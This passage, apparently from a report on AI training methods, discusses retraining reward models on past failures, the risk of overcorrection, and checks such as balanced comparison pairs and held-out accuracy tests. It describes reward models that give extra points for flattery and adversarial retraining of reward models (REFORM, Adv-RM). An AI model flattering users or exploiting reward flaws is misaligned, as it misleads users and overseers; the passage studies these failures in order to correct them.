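These figures may not apply to every set of past failures. The traditional tests in this comparison were coding tasks, exam questions and artificial scenarios, and none was a set of real prompts that models had failed. Such prompts might look much more natural, or they might stand out because so many are about dangerous subjects. The study didn't test either possibility. A developer could easily check by mixing these prompts with ordinary conversations and asking a model to pick them out.

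### Overcorrecting a reward model

Training on past failures can also do harm. Suppose a developer finds that a reward model gives extra points for flattery, and trains it on thousands of comparisons in which the flattering answer loses. If praise always loses in the new data, the reward model may learn to penalize all praise, even when an answer correctly tells a user that their business plan is sound.

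Evidence from older reading tasks supports the concern. Phang and colleagues cite studies in which training on questions written to fool a model improved results on other such questions but worsened them on data from unfamiliar sources. Another study they cite got better results when people collected the questions over many rounds. This may be because each round targets a newer model, so the data isn't concentrated on one model's mistakes.

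The direct evidence on reward models comes from REFORM and Adv-RM, which both retrain a reward model on failures they found. REFORM's reward model did little better than guessing when the original data was left out of retraining, and too many adversarial pairs made Adv-RM's final policy worse. Neither experiment establishes what proportion of failures is safe for other datasets.

A developer can guard against overcorrection by adding pairs in which the better answer has the suspicious feature, such as a pair where deserved praise is better than needless criticism. The developer can also set aside a random sample of ordinary comparisons and measure accuracy on it after every repair. With 1,000 comparisons and accuracy near 70%, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so this check would catch a large drop in accuracy but could miss a drop of one or two points.
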